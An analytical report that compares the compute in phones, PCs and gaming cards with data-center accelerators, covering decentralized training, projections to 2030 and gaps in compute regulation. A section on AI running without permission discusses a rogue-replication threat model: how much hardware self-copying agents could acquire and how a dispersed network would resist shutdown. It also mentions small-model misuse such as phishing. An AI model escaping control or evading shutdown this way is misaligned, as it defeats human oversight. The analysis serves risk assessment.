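Training is harder to spread out because machines have to keep exchanging model updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one full update of a 671-billion-parameter model takes about eight days at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second (7.5 MB/s). Training the model that way would take 5,000 years. Developers have found three main ways to send less data.

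One option is to communicate less often, with each participant training alone for up to 500 steps and then sharing only the overall change to its model. This lowers quality slightly, and more so as participants are added. Going from one participant to eight lowers quality as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data center to reach the same quality.

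Participants can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained this way. From every block of 4,096 numbers, a participant sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduces each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The participant saves the rest and adds it to later updates, so little is permanently lost. Each upload is about 2 GB, which a 60-megabit-per-second connection could send in under five minutes, although each participant also has to download everyone else's updates.

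Home users could not join that run because their hardware had too little memory. Every participant had to hold the whole model, which takes 1.15 TB in training at 16 bytes per parameter. Lidin and colleagues therefore expected each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 data-center accelerators.

The third approach is to divide the model itself. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split an 8.6-billion-parameter model called Pluralis-8B into seven stages, and each machine held only one. By the same rule, a stage needs about 20 GB, roughly what a 24 GB gaming card can hold. The researchers compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, most with consumer graphics cards.

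| Model | Parameters | Training text | Approximate compute (operations) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | up to 112 H100s |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²³ | approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10²³ | at least eight B200s per participant |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²² | mostly consumer graphics cards |

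The compute column uses the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Covenant-72B was the largest model trained over the internet when it appeared in March 2026, and it roughly matched Meta's 2023 model, Llama 2 70B. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models such as Grok 4.

Pluralis-8B gives the best evidence on efficiency losses because people ran it on consumer cards. The system processed about 170,000 tokens a second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations of the participants' combined peak. This implies a combined peak of about 40,000 trillion operations a second, equal to about 41 H100s at 16-bit precision. The training used about 22% of that peak, while the comparison run on H100s used about 34% of theirs. Training over the internet was therefore 63% as efficient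 as the data-center run.

That figure comes from a small model and a few hundred machines. A 70-billion-parameter model would need over 50 stages of the same size, and the data would cross the internet many more times. Most of the machines would also have to keep participating. In smaller experiments, Avraham and colleagues found that quality suffered when fewer than about 85% of machines joined in averaging their results, but recovered once the researchers removed the failing machines. In Toth and Oprisa's simulator, which used a different method, training with 86% participation matched training with everyone present, and 61% participation was clearly worse.

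Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, suits scattered machines better because most of the work is generating attempts, which each machine can do alone. Prime Intellect, a startup that develops training over the internet, used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to decentralized training.

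### What phones have done and what researchers simulated

The case for training AI models on phones is based mostly on calculation. Xue and colleagues recorded the matrix multiplications of real training software but simulated the devices, the network and the failures. They assumed 5 to 7 trillion operations per second per phone, 30% utilization and uplinks of 5 to 10 MB/s. In their simulation, a central server with a 200-gigabit-per-second connection sent pieces of each multiplication to the devices and collected the results.

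They report that 512 such devices could process one batch for a 13-billion-parameter model in 16.6 seconds, half the time of a single A100, an older data-center accelerator. But elsewhere they give 1,037 seconds for the same model and batch with 1,024 devices. The uplinks favor the slower result:

131,072 tokens × 39,424 results per layer × 40 layers × 2 bytes ÷ 512 devices = 0.8 GB per device

Uploading that much at 7.5 MB/s takes 108 seconds, and that upload covers only the forward pass, which is roughly the first third of the work. Even if the whole batch took 108 seconds, the devices would use 3% of their peak. If it took 1,037 seconds, the 1,024 devices would use less than 0.2% of their peak and be about 30 times slower than the single A100.

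In a very small hardware test from the group's earlier paper, training a 125-million-parameter model for 100 steps took 3,510 seconds on a phone, 480 on a laptop and 250 on a professional graphics card. The phone used about a third less energy than the card, so energy use does not rule phones out. For a model ten times larger, which needed 15 phones, the group assumed that every phone had a steady 10 MB/s connection instead of measuring a real network.

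Across these uses, suitable gaming cards keep an estimated half of their speed, with a range of 20% to 70%. The low end allows for losses that grow as groups of cards get larger. For training on phones, the estimate should be 3% at most.

### How much one actor could direct

The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulates how proteins move. At its height it had 280,000 graphics cards, equal to about 0.14% of the gaming cards now in use. The same number of today's average cards would have a combined peak performance of about 26,000 H100e. Protein simulation suits scattered machines much better than AI training does, and participation was highest during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people wanted to help. Pluralis-8B attracted about a thousandth as many machines as Folding@home did.

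Payment might attract more hardware. Epoch AI points to Bitcoin, whose participants own about $30 billion of infrastructure. But they bought most of it to earn money from Bitcoin, so it is a weak guide to what owners of gaming PCs would contribute. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, conclude that decentralized AI projects have focused on showing that training is possible and still need to compare its cost with that of centralized services. Xue and colleagues estimate that coordinating phones costs about a fifth as much as renting eight A100s, but they count the phones as free and leave out some network charges.

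A central estimate of 0.1% is close to Folding@home's share of the pool, and a range of 0.01% to 1% covers both an ordinary project and one several times more successful. A company that updates the software on millions of devices could direct a far larger share if the owners agreed.

### Multiplying the factors

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in devices that hold a 30-billion-parameter model | 4% | 7% | 20% |
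| Share of time free | 10% | 33% | 75% |
| Share of speed left | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Share one actor could direct | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The central values give:

42 million × 0.07 × 0.33 × 0.5 = about 0.5 million H100e

42 million × 0.07 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.001 = about 500 H100e

If every owner of a suitable machine used it for AI while it was otherwise idle, the available capacity would be about 1% of the 41 million H100e running in data centers. Memory limits account for most of the reduction from the full dispersed pool.

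Multiplying all the low values for one actor gives 3 H100e, and multiplying all the high ones gives 44,000. Those extremes would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is about 30 to 7,000. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the share one actor could direct, so better data on how many people join such projects would improve the estimate more than a better count of cards.

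The factors are not fully independent. If local models became much more useful, owners would run them more, leaving less idle time on their devices for anyone else to use. An estimate for a future year that sharply raises the first factor should therefore also adjust the second.

### AI running without permission

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, considers what might happen if AI agents operated and copied themselves outside anyone's control. It finds no decisive barrier to such agents acquiring hardware, but its authors disagreed about whether the agents could reach 10,000 H100e. Critics reply that scattered consumer cards can't run useful agents, that any system that caused serious harm would provoke a determined effort to shut it down, and that such agents would have too little compute to keep up with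 the leading laboratories.

Enough hardware certainly exists to supply 10,000 H100e. An average gaming card with at least 24 GB of memory has a peak of 0.27 H100e, which falls to about 0.045 after the discounts for time and speed. Reaching the total would therefore take about 220,000 of these cards, or 2% of all those in use. That is nearly as many cards as Folding@home had in total, and twice the high estimate of what one actor could direct.

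Buying the hardware would be expensive and conspicuous. About 24,000 RTX 5090s have a combined peak performance of 10,000 H100e. They would cost $48 million at the launch price and draw up to 14 megawatts, as much as about 11,000 households. Renting 10,000 H100s at $6 an hour each would cost $1.4 million a day, though that many chips is only about 0.02% of running data-center capacity. Scattered home computers are unlikely to supply 10,000 H100e, so whether agents could reach that total depends mainly on how much money they could obtain and how carefully sellers and cloud companies check their customers.

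The critics' first point was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Agents such as Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B now run on local hardware, and if the lag Epoch AI found still holds, a model running on one top gaming card can match the leading models of early 2026 on short tests. But the point still applies to every phone and to the 95% of gaming cards with less than 24 GB of memory. Even on the better cards, long tasks quickly fill the memory.

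Their point about keeping up is well supported. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 170 times the amount of computing power in dispute in METR's analysis. That advantage would matter less if the leading laboratories deliberately slowed down, because agents outside anyone's control might not slow down too.

Even a small amount of compute could run many copies of a model. Five hundred H100e could handle about 11,000 conversations at once with a 30-billion-parameter model, each at around 44 tokens a second. That much compute is far too little to train a leading model but enough for a lot of routine work, harmful or not. Whether people would shut such a system down depends on how much damage it did and how hard they tried, which these figures don't measure.

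People can also misuse small models without any self-copying agent. Puri estimated the compute needed to run disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning and fake-image campaigns with models under 30 billion parameters. Most of the campaigns would run on one Apple desktop or a single V100, a data-center chip from 2017, and ten V100s would cover the most demanding estimate. Puri did not estimate whether the campaigns would succeed, and acknowledges that models this small may not yet be good enough for all of them.

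### Do compute rules reach small devices?

Most rules based on compute would cover neither these models nor the machines that run them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 40-billion-parameter model, the largest in Epoch AI's study that fits on an RTX 5090, would exceed that threshold only if its developer trained it on about 42 trillion tokens. Training Covenant-72B took about 5% of the threshold number of operations, and training Pluralis-8B took about 0.3%.

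Puri compared the misuse campaigns with harmless work such as transcribing calls, predicting protein structures and training recommendation systems. Each of these tasks needed more compute than any of the campaigns, so lowering the threshold enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the harmless work. Export controls leave a similar gap because they restrict advanced data-center chips but not the MacBooks Puri examined.

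Training over the internet could weaken rules further, because many rely on regulators being able to find a large training run in a few data centers. Kryś and colleagues also worry about whether a model could be shut down. An open-weight model is already hard to recall, but running it at scale normally requires large clusters of specialized chips, where authorities can intervene. A network of independently owned machines would have no single operator that authorities could order to stop.

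For now, limited memory and the small number of capable machines limit that risk. The machines that can run a 30-billion-parameter model have about 1% of the usable capacity of data centers, and the largest models trained over the internet still relied mostly on data-center chips. Kryś and colleagues expect compute, and export controls on it, to remain important for the foreseeable future. Rules on chips and data centers can still limit who trains the largest models and who runs them for millions of users, but they do little to control a capable small model after its release, when anyone with a suitable gaming card can keep and run a copy.

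## Projecting both pools to 2030

In late 2026, the dispersed pool and the running data-center accelerators each have a peak performance of a little over 40 million H100e, but they are unlikely to stay level. If data centers keep growing at their recent pace, the dispersed pool will make up about 6% of the combined total at the end of 2030. If that growth slows to between 1.5-fold and twofold a year, the share will be 15–28%. Only a sharp fall in AI investment would keep the two pools close to equal.

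### The stock model

One formula covers every device class:

next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + units sold × compute per unit

The base case assumes that the memory shortage lasts until late 2028, as IDC expects, and that accelerator sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

| Class | Sales in 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030 | Average speed of a new unit (trillion 8-bit operations/s) |
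|---|---|---|
| AI-capable phones | 486, 486, 510 and 536 million | 42, 50, 60 and 73 |
| AI PCs | 90, 90, 95 and 99 million | 48, 58, 69 and 83 |
| Gaming cards | 42, 41, 40 and 39 million | 270, 290, 348 and 418 |
| Data-center accelerators | 80, 200, 500 and 1,250 million H100e | already in H100e |

Sales of phones and PCs stay flat until the shortage ends, then grow 5% a year. Each year's new models are 20% faster than the previous year's. Card sales shrink by 2.5% a year, as Peddie forecasts. New cards barely improve until the next generation arrives in 2028, then improve by 20% a year.

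Few AI-capable phones are old enough to retire yet, so the model removes 50 million in 2027, 100 million in 2028, 250 million in 2029 and 400 million in 2030, counting each at 35 trillion operations a second. That corresponds to a phone life of four to five years. For cards, the model assumes the 4.7-year life that Peddie's forecast implies, so the cards in use at the end of 2030 are those sold in the previous 4.7 years. It assumes that accelerators last five years, so it removes chips sold in 2022 in 2027.

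For phones in 2027, sales add 486 million × 42 ÷ 1,979 = 10.3 million H100e, and retirements remove 50 million × 35 ÷ 1,979 = 0.9 million. The table shows the same calculation for each class, in millions of H100e.

| Year end | Phones | AI PCs | Gaming cards | Accelerators sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 17.7 | 3.2 | 18.0 | 52 |
| 2027 | 17.7 − 0.9 + 10.3 = 27.1 | 3.2 − 0.1 + 2.2 = 5.3 | 18.0 − 2.0 + 5.7 = 21.7 | 52 − 0.3 + 80 = 132 |
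| 2028 | 27.1 − 1.8 + 12.4 = 37.7 | 5.3 − 0.2 + 2.6 = 7.7 | 21.7 − 3.0 + 6.0 = 24.7 | 132 − 1.3 + 200 = 330 |
| 2029 | 37.7 − 4.4 + 15.6 = 48.9 | 7.7 − 0.4 + 3.3 = 10.6 | 24.7 − 4.0 + 7.0 = 27.7 | 330 − 5.3 + 500 = 825 |
| 2030 | 48.9 − 7.1 + 19.7 = 61.5 | 10.6 − 0.6 + 4.1 = 14.1 | 27.7 − 5.0 + 8.2 = 30.9 | 825 − 13 + 1,250 = 2,062 |

Two smaller classes complete the dispersed pool. Gaming laptops grow in proportion to gaming cards, from 2.6 to 4.5 million H100e. Desktops and laptops with at least 96 GB of unified memory grow by 25% a year to 3.2 million machines, equivalent to about 0.4 million H100e. On the data-center side, chips sold in the last quarter of each year are not yet running.

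| Year end | Dispersed pool (million H100e) | Running accelerators (million H100e) | Dispersed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 42 | 41 | 50% |
| 2027 | 57 | 104 | 35% |
| 2028 | 74 | 262 | 22% |
| 2029 | 92 | 655 | 12% |
| 2030 | 111 | 1,636 | 6% |

The dispersed pool still grows 2.7-fold in four years, and phones account for almost two-thirds of the increase. Annual growth slows from 38% in 2027 to 22% in 2030 because the many phones sold since 2024 start to go out of use.

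### The break-even test

There is a quick way to check whether consumer devices could keep pace without running the whole model. Each year's additions equal units times compute per unit, so:

required growth in compute per device = growth of accelerator sales ÷ change in device sales

IDC forecasts that PC shipments will fall by 11.2% in 2027, according to TechSpot. For the total compute in PCs shipped that year to match Epoch AI's older growth rate of 3.3x, compute per PC would have to rise about 3.7-fold (3.3 ÷ 0.888). To match the newer rate of 2.5x, it would have to rise 2.8-fold.

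| Device sales | Change in units | Compute per device must rise, at 2.5-fold growth | At 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs, third quarter of 2026 | −20.1% | 3.1-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Phones, IDC forecast for 2027 | −12.6% | 2.9-fold | 3.8-fold |
| PCs, IDC forecast for 2027 | −11.2% | 2.8-fold | 3.7-fold |
| AI-capable phones and PCs, central estimate for 2027 | flat | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold |

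The last row is the fairest test because most of the devices disappearing from the market are cheap ones that could not run much AI. The first row uses the latest quarterly figure, from IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026).

New neural processors have been getting 10–33% faster a year, far short of every figure in the table. AMD's laptop chips once improved 3.1-fold between two generations, just enough to offset a 20.1% fall in shipments. But AMD would have to repeat that improvement every year, and its next one was far smaller. If sales stayed flat, a phone would need about 1,370 TOPS, or 0.7 of an H100, to keep pace until 2030.

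More sales can't close the gap either. If new phones get 20% faster each year, sales of AI-capable phones would have to double every year to match the growth of accelerator sales. Annual sales of these phones would then pass 2 billion in 2028, but IDC expects makers to ship 982 million phones of all kinds that year.

### Three scenarios

The base case assumes a long shortage and data-center growth that stays on trend. Its first year or two look feasible. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-center capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. Reaching 12 GW would mean that OpenAI's power capacity grew about 2.5-fold a year and its computing power grew even faster.

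By 2030 the same trend would strain the world economy. Spending on AI equipment, now approaching $1 trillion a year, would have to grow by more than 90% annually even if each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year. It would reach almost $14 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of world output. The accelerators sold that year would need roughly 250 GW, even with four more years of gains in chip efficiency. American power plants produce about 500 GW on average, based on the annual total in Blanchard and Burke. The 6% share for 2030 is therefore close to a lower limit, and the 22% for 2028 is the more useful result.

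A slowdown with cheaper memory is more plausible. In this scenario, memory prices stop rising in 2027 and fall in 2028, as TrendForce expects. Sales of AI-capable phones stay near 500 million in 2027, then grow by 20% a year to 864 million in 2030, about two-thirds of 2025 phone shipments. AI PC sales start at 95 million and grow at the same rate, and from 2028 gaming cards add 20% more compute each year than in the base case. The dispersed pool reaches 143 million H100e in 2030.

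In this projection, accelerator sales grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year from 2027. The upper end is close to an older forecast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario of very fast AI progress, projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year through December 2027. At that rate, the 52 million H100e at the end of 2026 would grow to 117 million a year later, compared with 116 million if sales double.

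A sharp fall in AI investment would change the balance most. It could start with lenders, because the biggest cloud companies are running out of their own money to spend. In June Epoch AI reported that their combined capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If spending on accelerators halved in 2027 and stayed at that level, while each dollar bought 30% more computing power every year, sales would drop from 32 million H100e in 2026 to 21 million in 2027, then recover to 46 million in 2030.

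Hunt reports that IDC doubts PC sales would rebound in such a slump, but cheaper memory could still allow some recovery. The table therefore gives a range for the size of the dispersed pool, from the base case to the case with cheaper memory.

| Scenario | Running accelerators in 2030 (million H100e) | Dispersed pool in 2030 (million H100e) | Dispersed share, 2028 | Dispersed share, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
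| Long shortage, accelerator sales grow 2.5-fold a year | 1,636 | 111 | 22% | 6% |
| Memory recovers, accelerator sales double every year | 829 | 143 | 28% | 15% |
| Memory recovers, accelerator sales grow 1.5-fold a year | 375 | 143 | 35% | 28% |
| AI investment halves | 148 | 111–143 | 45–47% | 43–49% |

Even with half the investment, data centers would still have slightly more capacity than the dispersed pool, because operators would keep their existing chips and continue buying faster ones. Spending on accelerators would have to fall by about two-thirds and stay at that lower level for the base-case dispersed pool to match data-center capacity in 2030.

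### Memory capacity and bandwidth

The dispersed pool looks much larger in memory than in computing power, because phones have slow processors for the amount of memory they carry. A billion AI-capable phones with an average of 10 GB each hold 10 billion GB. AI PCs add 3.6 billion GB at 16 GB each. Gaming cards and gaming laptops add 2.4 billion GB, and large-memory machines add 0.2 billion GB, for a total of about 16 billion GB.

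Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists how many of each data-center chip were sold per quarter. Multiplying the units for the third quarter of 2025 by the memory in each maker's specifications gives about 380 million GB for 3.9 million H100e, or close to 100 GB per H100e, compared with 80 GB on the H100 itself. At that 100 GB per H100e, running accelerators have about 4 billion GB of HBM, and the dispersed pool holds 80% of the two pools' combined memory.

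The dispersed share of bandwidth is 59%, between the shares for memory and arithmetic. Phones at 68 GB/s, PCs at 137 GB/s and gaming cards at an average of about 425 GB/s can together read as much data per second as 60 million H100s.

If the memory shortage is long, the projections to 2030 keep memory per device flat, since IDC expects makers to economize on specifications. If supply recovers, the average phone in use has 12 GB and the average AI PC 20 GB. Average bandwidth rises by about a quarter for phones and PCs and by 40% for gaming cards. For accelerators, both memory and bandwidth grow at the same rate as H100e.

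| Dispersed share | Peak compute | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 50% | 80% | 59% |
| 2030, long shortage and accelerator trend | 6% | 17% | 7% |
| 2030, memory recovers and accelerators slow | 15–28% | 38–57% | 15–29% |
| 2030, AI investment halves | 43–49% | 69–77% | 45–51% |

On the base-case path, data centers overtake consumer devices in memory around the end of 2028, about two years after they do so in compute. That path may be physically impossible. At 100 GB per H100e, the accelerators sold in 2028 would need 20 billion GB of HBM, compared with about 13 billion GB of ordinary DRAM in all the phones and PCs sold in 2026. The accelerators sold in 2030 would need 125 billion GB. Memory makers would have to expand production enormously, or chip designers would have to use much less memory per unit of computing power. If accelerators in 2030 had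 half as much memory per H100e, the dispersed share of memory would be 29% instead of 17%.

The memory result matters less than its size suggests, because most of that memory is in devices too small to hold a large model. Gaming cards with at least 24 GB and large-memory machines together have about 0.4 billion GB. Counting only these cards and machines reduces the dispersed share of memory in late 2026 from 80% to about 10%.

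### After the usability discount

The discounts for model size, free time and lost speed come last because they vary by device. After these discounts, about 0.5 million H100e remain for a 30-billion-parameter model in late 2026, equal to 1.2% of running data-center capacity.

The first discount gets larger by 2030 if gaming cards stay as they are, because phones make up a growing share of the pool and can't hold the model. If cards with at least 24 GB keep their present 15% of all gaming-card compute, suitable cards and large-memory machines would have 5 million H100e of peak compute in the long shortage, or 4.5% of the pool instead of 7%. Running a third of the time at half speed, they would supply 0.8 million H100e. If the next generation put 24 GB into mid-range cards and doubled the share to 30%, the usable amount would be 1.6 million H100e.

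| Scenario for 2030 | Usable for a 30-billion-parameter model (million H100e) | Compared with running accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Long shortage, accelerators on trend | 0.8–1.6 | 0.05–0.1% |
| Memory recovers, accelerators slow | 1.0–1.9 | 0.1–0.5% |
| AI investment halves | 0.8–1.9 | 0.6–1.3% |

The usable amount grows in all three scenarios, by between 60% and nearly fourfold, even where its share falls sharply. The amount is the better guide to how many copies of a capable model could run outside data centers, and the share is more useful for comparing that capacity with what the large laboratories can deploy.

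Better small models could make more of the pool useful, but phones would deliver less than their peak compute. In the base case for 2030, phones have a peak of 61.5 million H100e. With the same losses as in 2026, they would deliver about 0.6 million H100e of actual arithmetic.

### Which inputs matter most

In the scenario where memory recovers and accelerator sales double every year, the dispersed share is 15% in 2030. The table varies one input at a time.

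| Input | Change | Dispersed share of peak compute in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of accelerator sales | 2.5-fold or 1.5-fold a year instead of twofold | 8% or 28% |
| Yearly speed gain of new phones and PCs | 10% or 33% instead of 20% | 13% or 18% |
| Delay before accelerators run | two quarters instead of one | 17% |
| Device sales | long shortage instead of recovery | 12% |
| Phone and PC retirements | none before 2031 | 16% |

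The growth of accelerator sales affects the projection more than all the other inputs combined, because it compounds over four years and its plausible range is wide. Better forecasts of phone and PC shipments would hardly change the result. Uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates of past sales also has a limited effect, because errors for different chips partly cancel and an error in the starting level does not compound.

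Usable capacity, by contrast, depends heavily on how large a model must be to be useful, and accelerator growth has no effect on it. If a 20-billion-parameter model is good enough, cards with 16 GB of memory also qualify, which nearly triples the peak compute of suitable machines. Memory on mid-range cards is therefore the main specification to track in the next generation of gaming hardware.

### Common errors

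Four mistakes account for most of the bad comparisons between the two pools.

- Mixing number formats. NVIDIA advertises its current gaming cards in 4-bit operations with sparsity. Reading those figures as dense 8-bit speeds would raise the gaming cards' contribution in 2030 from 8 to 33 million H100e, if NVIDIA still advertises that way.
- Comparing sales with stocks. The 42 million H100e in consumer devices is a stock that people bought over several years. Setting it against the 32 million H100e of accelerators sold in 2026 alone makes the dispersed pool look a third larger than data centers.
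- Counting every neural processor as usable. This error gets worse with time, since phones and AI PCs grow from half of the dispersed pool's peak compute in 2026 to about two-thirds in 2030.
- Extending a short trend. The number of AI-capable phones in use roughly doubled in a year, and four more doublings would give 16 billion, about two for every person on Earth. Sales of accelerators grew sixfold in 2023. At that rate, companies would buy 41 billion H100e in 2030.

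### Will AI work move to devices?

Published forecasts mostly concern where people will run AI, which depends on price and convenience as well as on the hardware they own. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted that almost all AI computing in 2026 would run in large data centers or on expensive company-owned servers. It expected running models, as opposed to training them, to account for two-thirds of AI computing that year, up from half in 2025. Newer ways of running models need much more computing, so Deloitte disagreed with the many people who thought this shift would favor cheap chips in phones and PCs. It cites an estimate that a model reasoning at length before answering uses over 100 times as much compute as one answering a simple request directly.

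Deloitte also argued that neural processors, which add only a few dollars or tens of dollars to a chip's value, can handle only simple requests such as summarizing an email. This is slightly overstated, because Hao and colleagues used phones to run repeated attempts, one of the compute-intensive methods Deloitte describes. But their models were small, so the experiment doesn't suggest that phones could do the work of large models.

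Deloitte's spending forecast has turned out too low. It expected capital spending on AI data centers to be $400–450 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2028, but Epoch AI's estimate of AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, though the two definitions may differ somewhat. Deloitte's forecast implies that spending grows about 53% a year. If the cost of compute kept falling 30% a year, the total computing power of accelerators sold would then roughly double annually. That growth rate matches the faster of the two slowdown cases, in which consumer devices have 15% of peak compute in 2030.

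Blanchard and Burke, analysts at the Futurum Group, expect devices to play a larger role later in the decade, with home AI hubs similar to NVIDIA's DGX Spark entering the market between 2028 and 2030. They argue that for now the hubs cost too much, household devices aren't designed to work with them, and data centers can still handle most U.S. demand. Robots could change this by sending their heaviest computing to a hub in the same house, which would use less battery power.

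Their scenario of hubs in 86 million homes is an illustration, not a forecast. At 0.13 H100e each, the hubs would have 11 million H100e of peak compute, about a tenth of the dispersed pool in 2030. They would increase usable capacity by a far larger proportion, since every hub with 128 GB could hold a 30-billion-parameter model. After the same discounts for time and speed, the hubs would supply 1.8 million H100e, more than all the other suitable machines in the base case.

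The number of large-memory machines would have to almost triple every year to reach 86 million by 2030, but it is probably growing by about a quarter a year. The hubs would also need 11 billion GB of memory, nearly as much as in all the phones and PCs sold in 2026. With the shortage likely to last into 2028, a few million hubs by 2030 is a more realistic guess.

The case that the hubs would save energy is also weak. Blanchard and Burke calculate that hubs running eight hours a day would relieve data centers of 56 TWh a year. This is the roughly 35 TWh the hubs use while active, plus 60% for a data center's cooling and other overhead. But OpenAI's data centers draw about 1.1 kW per H100e, including overhead, so they would use only about 35 TWh to provide the same peak compute. The hubs would use 49 TWh in total because they also draw power while idle. They would therefore add about 14 TWh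 instead of saving 7 TWh, and processing many requests together in data centers would increase the difference.

Both firms have a commercial interest in their forecasts. Deloitte advises the companies that would buy AI servers, and its forecast includes a market of more than $50 billion for servers on those companies' own premises. The Futurum Group sells research, consulting and marketing help to technology vendors, and Blanchard and Burke urge makers of AI hardware to develop home hubs. Deloitte's conclusion about 2026 fits the hardware counts, which come from other sources. The forecast for home hubs has much less support, because it depends on falling prices and on household robots that few people own.
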